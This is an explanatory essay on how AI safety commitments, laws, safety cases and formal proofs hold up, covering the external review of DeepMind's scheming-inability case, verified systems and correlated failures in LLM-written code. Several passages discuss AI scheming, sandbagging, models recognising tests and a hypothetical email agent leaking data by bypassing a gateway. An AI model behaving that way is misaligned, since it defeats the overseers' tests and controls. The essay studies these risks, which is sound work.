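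Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity floor to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could also train a finished model to predict text slightly worse, which would keep its perplexity above the floor while leaving its useful abilities mostly intact. Kaplan's objections seem strong against using perplexity as the only measure but are weaker against using it as one of several, since a sudden drop would still be a useful warning.

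### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes some of these commitments enforceable. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

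Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine as well as embarrassment. But because the company writes the framework, the law also gives it a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaching the policy therefore doesn't automatically break the law, although the law's ban on misleading statements may still cover what Anthropic writes about its risks.

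If a commitment doesn't state clearly when it applies, people can dispute whether it was broken, as an early complaint shows. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

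New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Under the amendments agreed at the time, it applies from January 1, 2027, so its penalties have not yet been able to change anyone's conduct. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

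The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers companies a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

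For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $300 million, which could easily exceed what it would gain by skipping a safeguard. A fine of $1 million probably wouldn't, even if the developer were certain to pay it, so California's law works mainly through publicity and the threat of investigation. Anthropic's declaration of November 10 also carries a different legal risk, because American securities law makes companies liable to investors for false statements in such filings.

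### Commitments that show their argument

People who rely on a bare commitment have to trust the company's judgment. A safety case is also a declaration, but the company has to show its reasoning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the three elements of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The kinds of evidence they list include formal methods, experiments, operating records and expert judgment.

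For the email agent, the main claim might be that the agent leaks confidential data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The proof about the gateway supports a narrower claim, that every outside email has a recorded approval. Suppose trials show that the agent tries to send confidential data in 1 in 500 tasks and that the employees who approve messages miss 5% of these attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a leak rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so the company needs slightly better figures to support its claim. The company also needs an engineer's judgment that no mail bypasses the gateway, and a reason to think that employees are as careful at work as in the trials. A safety case sets out these steps in writing so that critics can challenge each one separately.

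Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this structure in its section on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One of its eight main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these are that such misalignment is unlikely, and the other two are only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

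The four arguments aren't fully independent. Models that recognise tests could undermine at least two of them, because Anthropic also learned about its earlier models partly by testing them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. As with any calculation of a small risk, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the estimated risk.

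### Outsiders examine Google DeepMind's safety case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Let $H$ be the claim that it can cause such harm, $S$ that it can act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and what situation it is in. The argument is then

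$$H \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } A), \qquad \text{not } S \text{ or not } A, \qquad \text{therefore not } H.$$

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack one of the two premises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) attacked both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on the review for about one day a week for three months.

The first premise relies on the idea that humans under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are extremely stealthy. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes,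 and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything, and an AI system with the same access could make a similar change.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because it lost less than $500 million and the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They had to supply a definition because DeepMind's safety case has none. The safety case also doesn't specify what "internal deployment" covers. A model that only a few researchers use is much less dangerous than one that many of Google's roughly 185,000 employees use to work on Search, Android and Chrome.

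The second premise rests on tests in which Gemini did poorly. The reviewers consider this moderate evidence that the model can't reliably do these tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in real use, because the tests cover few kinds of situation and DeepMind hasn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. The reviewers also point out that developers want their products to have more situational awareness, so DeepMind is working toward models for which the premise would be false. They recommend that a safety case describe what would invalidate it.

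The review judges the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is too harsh. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument, which made such detailed criticism possible. A bare announcement that the model was safe would have given them much less to examine.

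### Objections from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since used them for aircraft, cars and hospitals. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers use the term but leave out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins, use it to find and reduce hazards, and update it until they retire the system. AI safety researchers mostly write theirs after the model is built, to justify deploying it.

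Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For AI, the equivalent might be changing the training so that a model never learns how to make biological weapons, instead of testing afterwards whether it will explain how. They also find smaller errors, such as a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but omits the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision already made.

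Lee and colleagues explain why AI developers find the older method hard to follow. Aircraft engineers know what each part is supposed to do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not even know when that model changes. These difficulties are a good reason for AI developers to test more than aircraft engineers do, but they should still consider hazards early, because they can take safety into account when choosing the training data, the tools a model can use and who gets access to it.

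Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases more generally. He thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI companies will write proper safety cases. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to stop looking for problems once its argument seems good enough, which is a strong reason to have someone else challenge the argument.

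### Assurance cases that a machine can check

A proof checker can take over part of that job if the claim is about conventional software. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Accord, a system that uses language models to construct assurance cases for C libraries. An assurance case is the same kind of structured argument as a safety case, but its main claim need not be about safety. Here, the main claim is that the library meets its requirements.

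Accord writes a specification for each function and a proof that the code meets it, and Rocq checks the proof. For a library without a main program, Accord also describes the order in which other programs may call the functions. In the last step, validation, people judge whether the specifications match the requirements.

One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why a checker can't do this. A library for lists of numbers has a function that adds a number to the front of a list. The first specification guarantees only that the result is some list, which would also allow a function that throws the whole list away. Another function, which computes a list's length, is safe only if the list has at most 2,147,483,647 entries, the largest number its counter can hold. A caller who knows only that the result is "some list" can't rule out a longer one. The better specification guarantees that the result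 is the old list with the new number in front, so the caller can work out its length. Rocq accepts the proofs for both specifications, although only the second is useful to the caller.

Li and colleagues tested Accord on seven pieces of software, including three modules of the cryptographic library openHiTLS. They proved that all 259 functions they selected are free of memory errors, under assumptions they list. For two of the seven, they also proved that the functions compute the right results. They estimate that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours for each piece. In one of the openHiTLS modules, Accord had written a specification that was valid only if programs called certain functions in a particular order. A person who asked why found that the code could otherwise read past the end of a block of memory, and the library's developers have since fixed the bug.

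## When a proof about one part does not cover the whole system

The openHiTLS functions that Accord checked are safe only if other programs call them in a certain order. Most proofs about a component come with a condition like this, and AI products have many components. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as content filters and user interfaces, and lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction. For that approach to work, somebody has to show that each component's condition holds in the finished system.

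### The contract rule

Suppose that component $A$ guarantees a property $G$ provided that its surroundings satisfy $E$, and that someone has proved that component $B$ always ensures $E$. Then the two together have the property $G$:

$$A \text{ satisfies } (E \Rightarrow G),\quad B \text{ satisfies } E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \text{ joined to } B \text{ satisfies } G.$$

This is valid because every run of the joined system is a possible run of both $A$ and $B$. So $E$ holds in each run, and therefore $G$ does too.

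CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code, shows how useful the rule can be. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) describe its machine-checked theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program that never does anything C leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code does. An engineer who proves that a C program has no undefined behaviour and computes the right results can therefore conclude that the compiled program computes them too, without a separate proof about the assembly code. But both proofs have to use the same definition of C. If the definitions differ on what happens when a sum is too large, for example, the $E$ in one proof isn't quite the $E$ in the other, and the rule doesn't apply.

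For the email agent, $A$ is the gateway and $G$ is its rule about recorded approval. $E$ has at least three parts: every email leaves through the gateway, only approvers can add to the approval log, and no address on the inside list forwards mail to the outside. Suppose the customer installs a firewall, a program that decides which network connections to allow, and someone proves that it blocks every connection from the agent's server except those to the gateway. This establishes the first part of $E$. If the customer later opens the firewall so that the agent can browse the web, the agent may find a web form that sends email. The first part of $E$ is then false, and the contract rule no longer supports any conclusion about the customer's mail.

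The firewall's proof has conditions too. For example, it assumes that the server has no second network connection, such as a wireless card, that bypasses the firewall. Each new proof can establish some of these conditions, but it will have conditions of its own, so at some point a person has to look at the machine.

### Contracts that depend on each other

Sometimes two components rely on each other. Suppose a separate approval service writes the approval log, and approvers log in to that service with a code emailed through the gateway. The gateway guarantees that only approvers receive these codes, provided that every log entry is genuine. The approval service guarantees that every log entry is genuine, provided that only approvers receive the codes. The contract rule cannot be applied here because it has to start from an unconditional guarantee, and neither component provides one.

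The conclusion is still correct if each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. Let $G_n$ be the statement that codes have reached only approvers up to step $n$, and $E_n$ the statement that all log entries up to step $n$ are genuine. Both are true at the start, when there are no codes or entries, and the two contracts are

$$E_n \Rightarrow G_{n+1}, \qquad G_n \Rightarrow E_{n+1}.$$

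A first forged approval would require an earlier stray code, which would require an even earlier forged approval, so both statements are true at every step.

This argument fails for liveness properties. Suppose the gateway eventually delivers each code if someone eventually approves the message that contains it, and the approver eventually approves the message if the code eventually arrives. If both wait forever, no code arrives, but neither breaks its contract because neither condition is ever met. There is no first step at which something went wrong, so there is nothing for the argument to rule out. Safety properties have a similar problem if each component relies on what the other does in the same step. In the early 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general conditions under which circular contracts are valid, including that the assumptions must be safety properties.

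### A library that is safe to read from once

In OSS-Verify, the condition $E$ is that a program makes exactly the calls in the harness. Lim and colleagues wrote a small library to show what a proof with this condition can miss. The library reads a stream of bytes. Its open function creates a handle, a record that contains the length of the stream, $c$, and the current position, $p$, which starts at 0. Its close function deletes the handle. The read function takes a number of bytes, $\ell$, and does the following:

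1. If $p \ge c$, it stops, because there is nothing left to read.
2. If $\ell > c$, it reduces $\ell$ to $c$.
3. It copies $\ell$ bytes, starting at position $p$.
4. It adds $\ell$ to $p$.

The mistake is in step 2, which should reduce $\ell$ to the number of bytes that remain, $c - p$. The library's harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. Since $p$ is 0 at the first read, $c$ and $c - p$ are equal and the mistake has no effect. OSS-Verify could therefore prove that the harness never crashes on any input below 64 MB, and the theorem would be true.

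Now suppose a program reads a 64-byte stream in portions of 40 bytes. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves the position to 40. At the second read, 40 is still less than 64, so step 2 changes nothing and the function copies bytes 40 to 79. The stream ends at byte 63, so the last 16 bytes come from whatever is next in memory, which could be a password. It is normal to call a read function repeatedly until it reaches the end of the stream.

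Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" that covers every legal sequence of calls and no illegal ones. It treats its input as a list of instructions, in which each pair of bytes selects a function and an argument. It also tracks whether a handle is open, and skips any read or close when none is. Calling the functions in random order without this check would not solve the problem, because the harness would sometimes read from a handle it had already closed, and the resulting crash would make the theorem false even for a perfect library.

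An AI agent works out the rules for legal calls from the library's code and documentation. It writes the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, the rule that no read comes before the first open is

$$\neg\,\text{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{open},$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means that the left side stays true until the right side happens, if it ever does. Some inputs to the new harness produce two reads of 40 bytes, so anyone who tries to prove that it never crashes will run into the bug.

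Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29 of the libraries in OSS-Verify, which raised the average share of a library's functions that the harness calls from 22% to 89%. For cJSON, it rose from 6.5% to 100%. Running the new harnesses as ordinary tests also exposed new bugs, so the gap exists in real libraries as well as invented ones. They left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and people couldn't properly review a harness that large. This is a serious limitation because much other software depends on these two libraries for its security.

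The new harnesses also make proofs harder. Because the calls can come in any legal order, the prover needs an invariant that every function preserves, which here is $p \le c$. A correct read function copies at most $c - p$ bytes, so it can't move the position past $c$. The faulty one can move the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so the proof fails at the faulty line. For a real library, the invariant has to describe all the data that persists between calls, and the prover has to prove it for compiled code. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

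The harness also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it's easy to get slightly wrong. Lim and colleagues want a proof to cover "every well-behaved client", meaning every program that uses the library correctly. But the example harness they print never reads more than 63 bytes at once, although its buffer holds 64, and it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes or has two handles open at the same time. A proof about this harness would miss a bug that appears only when a program has two streams open at once. These gaps would be simple to fix once someone noticed them.

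### ACAS Xu in flight

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover one piece of advice at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole flight loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft, the turn changes the networks' inputs, and the networks give new advice a second later.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice instantly by turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the positions, speeds and directions of the aircraft to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one instead of analysing the inside of the networks.

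The search then works backwards from collisions, which Bak and Tran define as two aircraft at the same altitude within 500 feet of each other. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the computer calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. It repeats this step second by second. If no earlier positions remain, the system prevents every collision in that group. If the search reaches positions where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found an encounter in which the system fails to prevent a collision.

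The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened with the original networks, without any rounding. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately advises a turn, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A designer would want the system to give this advice, so a proof about the networks alone wouldn't reveal a problem. The assumption that a turn at this distance comes early enough is wrong here. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

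Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But ACAS Xu is supposed to work at speeds from 100 feet per second up, and 1,000 feet per second is close to the speed of sound. The original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second, just below the range the proof covers.

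Even this limited proof covers only the rounded version of the system, and it measures the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two measurements. Bak and Tran think they could extend the method to cover the time in between.

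For comparison, they also ran random simulations. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters produced about 17 collisions. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, there was about one collision in 20 million encounters, so a test of 1.5 million would usually have found none. These results show that several years of proofs about the prototype's networks had not established that the system would prevent collisions. Because the prototype was an early one, they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

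### Where the bugs were in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined what goes wrong around a proof in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol meant to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server fails. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

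The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Some of the failed assumptions were:

| System | What went wrong | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | The server crashed when it received part of a request | Requests arrive in one piece |
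| Verdi | A request that contained a line break ran as several commands | Users never put line breaks in requests |
| Verdi | A crash during a backup destroyed the saved data | Nothing interrupts a backup |
| Verdi | The leading server ran out of memory while helping one that was over 500,000 requests behind | Memory is unlimited |
| Chapar | An old update arrived twice and overwrote a newer one | The network never duplicates messages |
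| IronFleet | The server still passed verification after researchers disabled its check for repeated requests | The specification covers everything that applications need |
| IronFleet | The build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed | If the tool finds no errors, the proof succeeded |

The memory problem was in code that Rocq had generated from the verified part of Verdi. The theorem about that code was true, but it didn't cover memory. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that their specification had a bug, although a system without protection against repeated requests could process a payment twice. They said they had never understood the guarantee to include that protection, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

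Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar covered only safety properties, which a stopped server doesn't violate.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12. The comparison isn't fair, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users to find bugs. But protocols are the part people find hardest to get right, so the difference is still good evidence that the proofs worked. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code.

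The connecting code and specifications are typically only a few hundred lines long, so heavy testing is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes, return false error reports, and check that the verifier rejects incorrect programs. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert. Six of CompCert's bugs were in unverified code that processes the C program before the verified part does. For example, C's rules make the comparison "−1 ≤ (1 and $x$)" true for every $x$, but the compiled program treated it as false.

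Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. One PowerPC instruction stores a number in 16 bits, but the model did not limit the number's size. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, would reject numbers that were too large. It did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its verified middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. They also found bugs elsewhere in CompCert, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the code where those bugs had occurred.

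The boundary between verified and unverified code can also be hard to see. Most of CompCert is written in Rocq (then called Coq), which translates it into OCaml, and the translated code calls some functions that people wrote directly in OCaml. A Rocq function always returns the same answer for the same input, but an OCaml function can count how often it has run and return a different number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short program for which Rocq accepts a proof that two calls to such a function return equal answers, although the answers differ whenever the program runs. They found no mistake of this kind in CompCert, but its developers have to avoid such mistakes by reading the OCaml code.

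### Correct parts that leak a secret together

All of these failures involved a false assumption or an unproved property. But a combination of parts can also fail when each part has exactly the property its designers wanted. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for the capabilities of AI agents. Computer security researchers studied a version about secrets in the 1980s, including Daryl McCullough in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

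In *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) discuss a natural definition of secrecy called deducibility security. A system has this property if nothing the public can see rules out any possible sequence of confidential inputs. They point out that this may be a good definition for a whole system, but that two systems can each satisfy it and still leak confidential information when connected.

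For example, suppose program $A$ receives confidential messages from staff and also exchanges messages with another program, sending its own at unpredictable times. At the end of the day, it publishes whether the total number of messages it received and sent was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the messages it received, because however many there were, the messages it sent could have made the total odd or even. Program $B$ works the same way but has no contact with staff. Each program satisfies the definition.

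Now connect them, so that each program's confidential messages go to the other. Suppose that staff send $x$ messages to $A$, that $A$ sends $m$ messages to $B$, and that $B$ sends $n$ messages to $A$. The totals are

$$A:\ x + m + n, \qquad B:\ m + n.$$

The difference is $x$, so if one program publishes "odd" and the other "even", staff must have sent an odd number of messages. If staff send one message on days with merger talks and none on other days, anyone who reads both announcements knows whether there are talks.

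The leak appears because connecting the programs removes possible runs. When they were separate, the numbers of messages each sent and received could vary independently. Once they are connected, the only runs left are those in which both programs count the same messages between them. Schneider observed that removing runs never violates a safety property, but it can violate secrecy, which requires certain alternative runs to exist.

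McLean (1994) makes this point precisely in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*. A system that can produce any public output after any confidential input is secure. But in some of its runs the public output repeats the confidential input, and a system with only those runs is completely insecure. So this kind of secrecy, like the email agent's, is a property of the whole set of runs. The contract rule works because every run of the joined system is also a run of $A$, but that doesn't determine which of $A$'s runs are missing from the joined system. McLean notes that Abadi and Lamport's principle for composing specifications doesn't apply either.

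Feedback often causes the problem. If $B$ sent its messages to a third program instead of back to $A$, the totals would be $x + m$ and $m + n$. Their difference would depend on $n$, which outsiders don't know, so the leak would disappear. McCullough conjectured that non-interference, a closely related form of secrecy, survives composition when there is no feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this and found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving the property. An AI agent that uses tools always has feedback, because it reads each tool's output before deciding what to send next.

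Another solution is to require a stricter property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. Roughly, it requires that a confidential input never change what the public side of the system can do next. Program $A$ fails this test, because each confidential message changes what it would publish if the day ended at that moment. Connecting restrictive systems, with or without feedback, always produces another restrictive system.

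A strict property also excludes components that would be harmless where they are actually used. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) made this objection in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*. They proposed taking a component's actual connections into account, with conditions on what the component relies on and what it guarantees, which is again a contract. Program $A$ would keep its secret provided that no program it exchanges messages with publishes anything about how many messages are exchanged, and an engineer who checked this condition would refuse to connect $A$ to $B$.

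### Universal composability

Similarly, a cryptographic protocol that is secure on its own may fail when an attacker runs several copies of it at once or combines it with another protocol. In 2001, Ran Canetti published a definition of security, called universal composability, that is meant to hold when a protocol is combined with copies of itself or with any other protocol.

The definition compares the real protocol, $\pi$, with an ideal version, $F$, that does the job perfectly. For private messaging, $F$ could be a trusted courier who delivers every message and reveals only its length. The environment, $\mathcal{Z}$, stands for everything else: the users, the other programs they run, and any other protocols. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, communicates with the attacker throughout, and finally guesses whether it has been dealing with $\pi$ or $F$. The protocol is secure if, for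 every attacker $\mathcal{A}$, there is a simulator $\mathcal{S}$ such that

$$\text{for every } \mathcal{Z},\quad \mathrm{Real}(\pi, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{Z}) \approx \mathrm{Ideal}(F, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{Z}).$$

Here $\approx$ means that the environment's guess is hardly better than chance. The simulator must convincingly imitate the attack using only what $F$ reveals, such as the lengths of the messages. If it can do this, the real attack gives the attacker only what the courier would have revealed anyway.

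Program $A$ would fail this test before anyone connected it to $B$. The environment can play the part of $B$, so it has $m$ and $n$ and can compute from the announcement whether $x$ is odd. A simulator without access to $x$ would have to guess what to announce, and would be wrong half the time.

Canetti proved that a protocol that meets the definition can replace the ideal version inside any larger system. If the replacement made a noticeable difference to the larger system, the rest of that system would be an environment that can tell $\pi$ from $F$, and under the definition no such environment exists. If the system uses many copies of the protocol, the same argument applies to each replacement in turn. Designers can therefore analyse a large system as if it contained trusted couriers, which is much easier than analysing all the protocols together.

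But the definition is very demanding. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed, also in 2001, that two parties with no outside help cannot meet it even for a task as simple as a digital sealed envelope, where one party fixes a value now and reveals it later. They can if everyone has access to a random string that neither party chose. The security of the whole system then depends on where that string came from, because whoever generated it may have kept information that lets them open every envelope. Also, if a phone takes slightly longer to encrypt with some keys than with others, and the model leaves out time, an attacker who measures the difference may learn the key without contradicting anything Canetti proved.

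## Failure rates and safe behaviour in combined systems

Canetti's theorem lets designers combine proofs, but most parts of an AI agent have only measured failure rates. What these rates imply about the whole agent depends on whether its parts tend to fail together.

### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Suppose that a long task takes the email agent 1,000 steps, and that each step goes wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

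$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

For a 99% chance of finishing without an error, the agent could get only about one step in 100,000 wrong.

If the steps aren't independent, their failure rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$ still set limits:

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one failure}) \;\le\; p_1 + \dots + p_n.$$

For the 1,000 steps, the limits are 0.1% and 100%. The chance is at the lower limit if all the errors occur in the same few tasks, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions at the start. It reaches the upper limit if no two errors occur in the same task. For a task of ten steps, the upper limit is 1%, and the answer under independence is 0.996%. So when the rates are small, an engineer can add them up to get a safe upper limit that is hardly any higher than the answer under independence.

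Independence matters much more for backup safeguards. Suppose the company installs two filters that look for confidential data in outgoing messages, and each misses 1% of it. A leak now requires both to miss. If they fail independently, this happens with $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, of confidential messages. Without independence, all we know is that

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2),$$

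which allows anything from 0 to 1%. At 1%, the second filter is useless because it misses exactly the same messages as the first. Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the filters jointly miss 0.109% of confidential messages, about 11 times as many as under independence.

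The misses can be correlated even if the filters' makers worked separately, because some messages are harder to judge than others. Suppose that 2% of confidential messages contain the secret only in a photograph of a document, and that each filter misses a random half of these and catches everything else. Each filter then misses 1% of confidential messages. Both filters miss a quarter of the photographs, or 0.5% of all confidential messages, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if the misses were independent. An attacker who sends only photographs gets a quarter of them through.

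The company could avoid this problem by testing the two filters together. But by the rule of three, it would need 100 times as many confidential messages to show that the filters jointly miss less than 0.01% of them as to show that one filter misses less than 1%. Testing each filter separately and multiplying the miss rates is therefore tempting.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had the same hope for conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

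Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. All 27 finished programs had passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

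Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such inputs from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Separating the programmers geographically didn't help much. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. For example, three points are on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

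Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory predicts, and that engineers should wait for more evidence before using it where lives are at stake. They had studied only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that the method is useless.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program much easier to produce, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests.

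The result was similar. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs they came from different agent systems. Most of the failures came from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

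Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that the technique is useful, but the averages are a little misleading. More than half of the 387 comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs and at most 419. So voting protected against the one bad program, but it couldn't correct the mistake about circles when two of the three programs had made it.

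A broader study covers 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the possible benefit voting provides:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability with voting} - \text{average reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability expected under independence} - \text{average reliability of one program}}.$$

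Groups of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.43, and groups of five had 0.44. Effectiveness was below 0.3 when one model had written all the programs in a group. With five programs, voting raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. It would have raised the share to roughly 95% if the programs had failed independently.

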